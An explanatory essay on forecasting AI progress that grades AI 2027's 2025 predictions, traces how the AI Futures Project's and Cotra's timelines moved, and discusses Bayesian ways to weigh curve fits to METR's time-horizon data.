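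In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 from its AI 2027 scenario. It measured the pace of progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means that reality kept up and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65.

The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. It rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, later than the predicted June, but its revenue of about $20 billion a year exceeded the predicted $18 billion.

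The 0.65 figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the AI Futures Project averaged by category to stop those seven from dominating the result. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The group prefers 0.65 because computing power is less central to what it wants to track. That reason is sensible, but it would be more convincing if the group had chosen the method before seeing the results.

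Time horizon shows why it matters to decide in advance which forecast to score. Horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the AI 2027 model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the faulty graph that the group had published. It is fair to score the graph because readers had seen it, but the comparison with the model run is the better test of the model.

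A revised estimate lowered the grade for AI's effect on research speed. After AI 2027 came out, METR published a trial in which experienced developers took longer when they could use AI tools, and the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate for early 2025. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was then about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. As someone from the project explained in a comment, this arguably made the grade too harsh, because AI had become more useful during the year.

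A pace of 0.65 is also less of a miss than it sounds, because the scenario was already faster than its makers' medians when it came out. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, and Kokotajlo's own median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was working on it. At 0.65 of the scenario's pace, its superhuman coder would arrive 35 months after April 2025 instead of 23, in March 2028. By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 0.7 to 0.9. In November they calculated that AI was speeding up its own development by an amount the scenario had not reached until five months later, though this comparison covers only one quantity, which nobody can measure well.

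### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Cotra came third in the 2025 survey. On January 14, 2026, she published her forecasts for the year. Her median for the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of December was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The longest at the time was about five hours, so her median implied about 2.3 doublings in the year.

METR soon estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, which was already more than half of those doublings. On March 5 Cotra wrote that her software forecasts "already feel much too conservative", and that it was no longer very plausible that AI agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months.

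Adjusting the long-run trend upwards was reasonable, but the adjustment was too small. She also points to evidence outside METR's tasks, such as agents writing a web browser and a C compiler from precise specifications, projects that would take people weeks or months.

Strictly speaking, Cotra's forecast had not failed in March, and it may never be possible to score it clearly. *The Customer Is the Builder* reports that the largest estimate in the series METR kept up until May was 17.4 hours, but that METR's tasks give reliable measurements only up to 16 hours. Taken at face value, 17.4 hours is below Cotra's median. METR's new suite from November has longer tasks, but it is a different test from the one she was forecasting. Anyone who publishes a forecast about a benchmark should say how it will be scored if AI models exceed the benchmark's reliable range before the forecast can be settled.

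### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The fullest public record of changing AI timelines belongs to the AI Futures Project. Its forecasts switch between milestones, which makes them easy to misread. By AGI it means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly an AI for which a company would give up all its human researchers. These are the medians as the group's posts give them, except that the last row is a year in which its authors think the milestone will probably arrive:

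| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | AGI | – | 2033 |
| August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | – |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

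The first five rows come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The group wrote it because several newspapers had made the delay look longer than it was. They had compared the AI 2027 scenario's date, which had been Kokotajlo's single most likely year, with the new model's prediction from median parameters, which were Lifland's by default. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by between two and three years.

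Most of the move to later dates came from changes to the models. Lifland's two-year change in July 2025 followed corrections to the AI 2027 model and METR's trial of AI tools. His change in November came from early results of the AI Futures Model. The old and new models' central dates for a superhuman coder are five years apart. Two of those years came from AI's smaller effect on research, and about one year each came from slower projected growth in chips and staff, from counting the computing power that experiments need, and from new parameter estimates. Only 0.6 of a year came directly from horizons having grown more slowly than the old model predicted.

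The April 2026 changes went the other way and came mostly from data. Kokotajlo and colleagues moved the medians for the Automated Coder to earlier dates, from late 2029 for Kokotajlo and from early 2032 for Lifland. (In December the two had given 2030 and mid-2032, slightly later than these starting points.) They cited METR's revised series and new AI models that had stayed on the fast trend. The revision is a different sort of evidence because it changed the measurements of AI systems that already existed. Kokotajlo had also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs, which no measurement required him to do. As calculated earlier, this accounts for about six months under steady growth, or around a third of his change.

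In August the group overhauled how it sets the Automated Coder's requirements, but the forecast dates hardly changed. Lifland and colleagues said their timelines were slightly shorter and their evidence noticeably better. Halstead's median was January 2029, between the other two. Lifland's 80% range was June 2027 to October 2070, so the medians in the table give a poor idea of how uncertain the forecasters were.

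New data, especially METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic, caused the November change. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Three months later, every author thought it would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown, and they gave a 35–65% chance of AGI before 2028. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had not predicted the acceleration but could not reach a firm conclusion.

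If AI really was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, this was a serious miss. In August, Kokotajlo's version of the model had given that a chance of under 4%, which earns a Brier score of at least 0.92, where 0 is perfect and a forecast of 50% would have earned 0.25. Even for a good forecaster, events given a 4% chance happen about once in 25 times. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration as low as 1.3-fold, in which case the miss largely disappears.

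The longer history suggests that Lifland made a different kind of error, updating too slowly. His median for AGI went from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031 in April 2025. Forecasters who use all their evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next change, but all five of his changes were to earlier dates. He has said that in 2022 he badly underestimated progress on two popular benchmarks. But his move to 2032 was partly a response to early versions of the AI 2027 model, whose errors he later had to correct. Kokotajlo's median reached 2030 in November 2020 and has been between 2027 and the end of 2030 in every AGI entry since.

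The group's November forecasts are again close to the dates in its original scenario, but they give little support to the model behind that scenario. If 2027 turns out to be right, the model's interpolation bug and its failure to account for diminishing returns will have happened to offset something else it left out, which the group has not yet identified.

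## How much weight a fit to the past deserves

A forecaster whose curve matches METR's data still has to decide how strongly to believe it. The two sides in the AI 2027 argument agreed that many different curves fit the data, but disagreed about how much a good or bad fit should change anyone's mind.

### Two curves that fit equally well

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a belief on evidence. For two rival curves, A and B, it can take this form:

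odds after the data = odds before the data × (probability of the data under A ÷ probability of the data under B).

Statisticians call the last factor the Bayes factor. If two curves make the data equally probable, it is 1 and the odds don't change. The geometric curve and the "quadexp" curve that titotal drew through METR's points fit about equally well. A forecaster who thought the geometric curve three times as likely before seeing the data should therefore still think so afterwards, and one who thought it a third as likely should keep that view too. The first will lean towards horizons of centuries by 2029 and the second towards horizons of weeks, though neither has misread the data.

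A fit to past data is much more useful for ruling curves out than for picking the right one. Linear growth in minutes fits METR's record so badly that the data would outweigh almost any initial confidence in it. Once the bad curves are ruled out, the forecaster has to choose among the rest on other grounds.

### The price of an extra parameter

A curve with an adjustable doubling factor d can always match the record at least as well as the exponential, so comparing best fits would unfairly favor it. Bayes' rule corrects for this by averaging the probability of the data over every value of d that the forecaster considered possible beforehand. If the forecaster considered all values from 0.8 to 1.1 equally likely, and only those between 0.9 and 1 match the record, all equally well, then the average is about a third of the highest probability, because the other two thirds of the range add almost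 nothing. The flexible curve's best fit must therefore make the data about three times as probable as the exponential does for the data to support both curves equally.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) approximates this penalty without needing a prior range:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L.

Here k is the number of fitted parameters, n is the number of data points, and L is the likelihood, or how probable the data are under the best-fitting version of the curve. Lower scores are better. An extra parameter adds ln n to the score, so it improves the score only if it raises ln L by more than half of ln n. With the 11 points in titotal's comparison, that threshold is about 1.2, so the parameter must make the data more than about 3.3 times as probable. If the errors follow a bell curve of unknown width, it must cut the sum of squared errors by more than about 20%.

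The bend in titotal's quadexp curve improves the fit by about as much as BIC penalizes the extra parameter. If 11 points are evenly spaced over six years, a bend of that size outweighs the penalty only when the points scatter around the curve by less than a factor of about 1.5. The six horizons in the earlier line fit scatter by about that much, so the forecaster's odds between a straight trend and a bent one should barely change. BIC is also an approximation for large samples, and 11 points is a small sample.

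The penalty applies only to parameters that someone fitted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, agrees with titotal that AI 2027's curve has more free variables than one would like for 11 data points, but adds that the forecasters set many of them without fitting them to the past. This matters for d, which Lifland guessed to be 0.9 without tuning it to the old measurements. The penalty therefore shouldn't count d, and the curve should get credit for how well it matches the measurements at that value.

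### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether a theory gains more support from a fact it predicted than from one it accommodated, meaning one used to build it. *State of the field*, a survey of the dispute, describes a scientist who already has her data and then announces them as a prediction. Most people would feel that she was cheating, a reaction that makes sense only if predicting a fact earns a theory more support than accommodating it.

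Early accounts of prediction counted a fact as predicted only if nobody knew it when the theory appeared. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, contrasts these with later accounts by John Worrall and others, which don't depend on timing. For Worrall, a fact is "use-novel" if the theory's makers didn't use it to construct the theory, even if the fact was already known. Astronomers had known about the odd drift in Mercury's orbit for over 50 years when Einstein's general relativity explained it, but the theory had no adjustable number that he could have set to match the drift.

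METR's 207-day doubling time was calculated from every point between GPT-2 and o3, so on Worrall's account none of those points can support it as a prediction. METR also got 172 days from recent AI models on longer tasks. GPT-2's horizon can support that figure because it wasn't used to calculate it, even though GPT-2 is the oldest model in the series. The repaired AI 2027 backcast also passes Worrall's test. The AI Futures Model passes less clearly, because backcasts were used to choose its parameters, including d, which makes its good match to past data less surprising.

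Hitchcock and Sober (2004) suggest in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that accommodation is a poor method only when the people doing it fail to guard against overfitting. A two-parameter line through 11 points leaves little room to overfit, so its doubling time is only slightly less credible for having been estimated from all the data. With a six-parameter curve, overfitting is a much greater risk, and a successful forecast of new data would be good evidence that the curve's maker had avoided it. A successful prediction is therefore most informative to readers who can't check how the forecaster chose the curve.

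Climate scientists face the same question when they use past temperatures both to tune a model and to argue that the model is sound. Critics call this double-counting. *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (Steele and Werndl, 2013) argues that it is entirely proper on a Bayesian view. Werndl's lecture slides, *Evidence and its role in calibration and confirmation*, compare two simple models, y = mt and y = nt². If the observations are y = 2 at t = 1 and y = 8 at t = 2, the best value of m is 3.6, which misses them by 1.6 and 0.8. Setting n to 2 fits both exactly. The same two observations therefore set n and favour the second model over the first. Similarly, METR's record both gives a doubling time of about seven months and favours exponential growth over linear growth.

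Steele and Werndl accept that strong claims for climate models are often unwarranted, but they don't blame double-counting. One limit is that this kind of comparison only ranks the models it includes, so an exponential that beats a straight line may still be the wrong curve.

Their later work is more favourable to the critics. In *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science* (2016), they find that cross-validation supports part of the case for keeping tuning data and test data apart. Cross-validation leaves out some of the data, fits the model to the rest, forecasts what was left out, and repeats this until every point has been forecast. In *Model-Selection Theory*, Steele and Werndl conclude that the usual intuitions are too crude and that the right rule depends on which account of confirmation one adopts.

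The choice of account affects METR's series. Here are two fits to the logarithms of the six horizons used earlier, one with a straight line and one with a squared term added:

| | Straight line | With a squared term |
|---|---|---|
| Total squared error, fitting all six points | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Total squared error, forecasting each point from the other five | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| Forecast for Claude Opus 4.6 (measured: about 12 hours) | 7.5 hours | 13 hours |

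Adding the squared term cuts the error on the fitted points by 42%. With six points, BIC favours the extra term if it cuts the error by more than 26%, so it favours the curve over the straight line, by about two to one. Cross-validation favours the straight line. When METR then measured Opus 4.6, the result was much closer to the curve's forecast, although METR's wide interval includes both forecasts. With so few points, a forecaster who tries several selection methods and reports only the one that favours their curve is overfitting in another way.

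### How close a match to demand

As a physicist, titotal wants a model to have "strong conceptual justifications or empirical validation with existing data" before anyone bases decisions on it, and thinks AI 2027's model had neither. Lifland and Kokotajlo set a less strict standard in the AI Futures Project's reply. They call backcasts useful but say they should not be "strongly constraining", because the data points are few and uncertain and because trends can change. They give much less weight to data points before GPT-3.5, and somewhat less to GPT-3.5 itself.

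They apply this standard in both directions. The record looks slightly superexponential, but they treat that as little evidence for superexponential growth. They also don't count a poor backcast heavily against the subexponential curve, which made up 10% of their original forecast. This approach leaves them with almost no empirical support for the value of d. Discounting the oldest points makes this worse, because the size of a bend grows with the square of the time span, so halving the span leaves a bend only a quarter as large.

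titotal's standard is a fair one for calling a forecast rigorous, but it is hard to use for assigning probabilities. Any probability that a forecaster takes away from the superexponential curve has to go to some other curve, and the alternatives haven't met the standard either. Zvi makes a related complaint, that titotal seems to give plain exponentials a strong head start without arguing for it.

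People also have to decide before better evidence arrives. Lifland gives the example of someone considering law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a career. Going may still make sense if there is a 10% chance of AGI before graduation, but anyone who ignores the question acts as if AGI were far away. titotal recommends plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty. Lifland generally agrees but finds the advice hard to interpret. Someone who spreads the probability of AGI evenly over the next thousand years would plan very differently from someone who gives even a little weight to what AI company staff expect.

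Zvi thinks titotal demands too close a match to past data. He thinks the superexponential curves describe a future effect, so nobody should expect them to match the past, and designing equations to do so isn't worth the effort. He would phase in the effect only once horizons reach at least several minutes. More generally, he thinks forecasters have to justify a modelling choice only if it changes the result.

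The drawback of this defence is that if doublings start getting shorter only at some later point, past data can't be evidence for the curve any more than against it, and the starting point becomes one more number to guess. Lifland's May 2025 update gave superexponential growth about a 90% chance of starting eventually, but delayed the start in most runs. titotal could not see why the type of growth should change partway. Lifland answered that the case for superexponential growth is stronger at long horizons, since going from 100 years to 1,000 seems much easier than going from one day to ten.

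The defence also doesn't cover AI's effect on research speed, which had already begun by 2025 in the AI 2027 model. Checking that part against past data was clearly worthwhile, because it exposed the interpolation bug. Lifland and Kokotajlo accept the distinction and consider the backcast of research speed more important than the exponential's backcast of time horizons, because they weren't claiming that the trend in research speed had changed.

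### When a distant backcast should miss

Some poor backcasts are exactly what the forecaster should expect. Suppose horizons doubled every seven months until January 2024 and every four months after that. A forecaster who has the current rate right and runs it backwards will match every point back to January 2024. Before then, the backcast shrinks too fast:

| Time before the change | Backcast too low by a factor of |
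|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 year | 2.4 |
| 2 years | 5.9 |
| 5 years | 86 |

If a change in the rate explains a backcast's misses, they should begin at the change and grow steadily further back in time, which can be checked. A change in the rate doesn't explain misses on points from after the change. If the rate really has changed, a match with the distant past can even be a bad sign, as Cotra found after giving the long-run rate most weight in January 2026.

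But a claimed change adds two parameters, a date and a second rate, and with 11 points BIC would require them to raise ln L by 2.4. It also makes the future less certain. If the trend has changed once in about six years, and changes come at random at that rate, there is a 39% chance of another within three years. Someone who explains away a poor backcast by saying that the trend broke should widen the forecast to allow for another break in either direction.

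### The argument from infinite horizons

The AI Futures Project's main argument for superexponential growth is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. METR's original paper gives a version of this argument that doesn't require the AI to outperform people. If an AI can complete every task that expert humans can, of any length, with at least an 80% success rate, its 80% horizon is infinite.

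The AI Futures Project adds the condition that, to count as succeeding, the AI must work as fast as a typical engineer at the company and use no more than a proportional share of computing power. Longer tasks then give the AI more time and computing power, so its success rate need not fall as tasks get longer. The group thinks that if an AI is better than people at long projects, its success rate could rise with task length, or fall but level off above 80%. In either case, the 80% horizon is infinite. The rate could also keep falling and drop below 80% at some enormous length, which would make the horizon finite. The group thinks this last case is substantially less likely but can't dismiss it.

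To test the idea, Lifland imagines human engineers sped up 100-fold. If an engineer has a chance p of completing a task in one attempt, 100 independent attempts give a chance of

1 − (1 − p)^100,

which is above 80% whenever p is more than about 1.6%. The weak point is independence. An engineer who fails at a ten-year project because of a mistaken idea may well bring the same idea to the next attempt.

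titotal objects to taking infinity literally. A thousand-year horizon already means doing what would take an immortal computer science graduate a thousand years. An infinite horizon would mean tasks that people could finish only if they had forever, and titotal sees no reason to expect AI to get there. The group replies that this confuses two meanings of task length. If length stands for how difficult a task is in itself, some tasks will always be too hard. If it stands for how long people take, the AI only has to manage everything that people can. Zvi takes the group's side. He argues that someone who can keep up an effort for a year has solved most of the problems of keeping it up for ten, and that AI doesn't age.

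The reply answers titotal's literal objection, but Filan raised a harder one in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). METR's task times come from people who succeeded. Suppose only one person in 10,000 can do a certain kind of task, and that person needs an hour. An AI that succeeds at such tasks 30% of the time is far better than people in general, yet its 50% horizon on them would be under an hour. Lifland agreed that this is unintuitive and said he prefers a definition in which the person always finishes eventually. That definition makes the argument cleaner, but the argument is then partly about a different quantity from the one METR measured.

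Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't give a date. In METR's version, horizons become infinite when AGI is deployed, which is the date the forecaster is trying to find. Horizons could grow exponentially for another ten doublings and speed up only after that. Lifland thinks a sudden change would be odd and expects a gradual one. From his own coding experience, he guesses that doublings become noticeably easier between tasks that take weeks and tasks that take months.

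His view suggests watching whether AI's success rate falls less steeply as tasks get longer, as it should if AI gets better at long projects in particular. That would mean a smaller β in METR's logistic formula. If β halved while the chance of success on one-second tasks stayed the same, the 50% horizon in seconds would be squared. o3's horizon of 110 minutes, or 6,600 seconds, would become about 44 million seconds, or six working years. Cutting β to a third would make it about 40,000 working years. Halving β would also raise the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon from about 5 to about 25. For GPT-5 the ratio was still 5.3, and Lifland told Filan that the flattening was "maybe not happening yet".

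Lifland has nevertheless raised his probability of superexponential growth to about 90%, from an original 45% that he set partly because other people disagreed with him. This multiplies the odds by about 11. To justify the same change, data would have to raise ln L by 2.4, after any penalty for extra parameters. That is a large change to base on an argument that leaves open when the speed-up begins. But the 90% covers values of d such as 0.99, which Lifland says is hardly different from an exponential in practice. His median of 0.92 is much harder to defend, and the argument for infinite horizons does little to support it.

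### Mixing curves and adjusting the result

Forecasters usually mix several curves, since neither the past data nor the arguments are enough to pick one. The AI 2027 model drew a curve at random for each run, using probabilities Lifland had assigned. The AI Futures Project now also mixes methods for setting the requirement for an Automated Coder. Each forecaster assigns weights to methods based on time horizon, coding uplift and revenue, and the model combines the results. Uplift gets the most weight, although time horizon is easier to measure. Time horizon is also a more direct measure of coding ability than revenue.

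titotal's critique ends with six curves that can all be said to fit METR's data if one accepts a plausible excuse for ignoring certain points. titotal endorses none of them and doesn't consider them equally likely, but they make a good example of a mixture. The dates below are when each curve reaches Lifland's threshold of ten work-years, and the starting weights are invented:

| Curve | Date | Starting weight | After two curves fail | After Opus 4.6 |
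|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| AI 2027's superexponential | end of 2026 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential at the 2024–25 rate | mid-2029 | 25% | 36% | 45% |
| Quadexp | mid-2031 | 15% | 21% | 20% |
| Exponential at METR's long-run rate | 2035 | 20% | 29% | 17% |
| Levels off at ten hours | never | 10% | 14% | 18% |
| **Chance by the end of 2029** | | **55%** | **36%** | **45%** |

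By December 2026 the first curve had failed and the second had only weeks left, so the example gives both zero weight. Dividing their combined 30% weight proportionally among the other curves moves the median from mid-2029 to mid-2031, although none of those curves has changed.

The last column uses METR's measurement of Opus 4.6, which was about 720 minutes. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, the fast exponential gives about 590 minutes for February 2026, quadexp gives 400, and the long-run exponential gives 295. If the typical error is a factor of two, the relative probabilities of METR's result under these three curves are 0.96, 0.70 and 0.44. The levelling-off curve also gets 0.96 because it should follow the fast exponential closely until it nears its ceiling. Multiplying each weight by its probability and rescaling gives the new weights.

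One noisy measurement thus favours the fast exponential over the long-run one by about two to one. It doesn't distinguish the fast exponential from the curve that never gets there. The answer still depends mostly on the starting weights, so anyone who publishes a mixture should publish those weights too.

Forecasters then adjust the model's output by judgement. In August 2026, Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He found this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Allowing a one-in-eight chance that something outside the model delays the milestone past 2035 would give roughly the same result.

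Lifland moves his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, and cites his record as a reason. His own median for a superhuman coder was 2030 when the AI 2027 model gave December 2028, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. His adjustments are smaller now because he considers the new model better tested. Allowing for unknown mistakes is sensible, but they don't always make the model's dates too early. Three months after the August forecast, METR's findings at Anthropic suggested that the model had predicted progress that was too slow.

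Finally, forecasters need some idea of how far ahead to trust a trend at all. The AI Futures Project uses a rule of thumb based on Lindy's law, that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. If today is a random moment in the trend's life, the chance that it lasts at least another y years is

a ÷ (a + y),

where a is its present age. The fast trend since the start of 2024 is about three years old. It would have to last another two and a half years to reach ten work-years in mid-2029, and the rule gives that a 55% chance. METR's long-run trend is nearly eight years old and would need about eight and a half more to get there in 2035, which has a 48% chance. The slower trend has lasted longer, but it also has to last longer to reach the threshold, so the rule gives little reason to prefer either.

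The rule is meant for people who don't know what keeps a trend going. A forecaster who expects growth in computing power to slow around 2028, or expects reinforcement learning to use up its share of the budget before then, should use that information instead of the rule.
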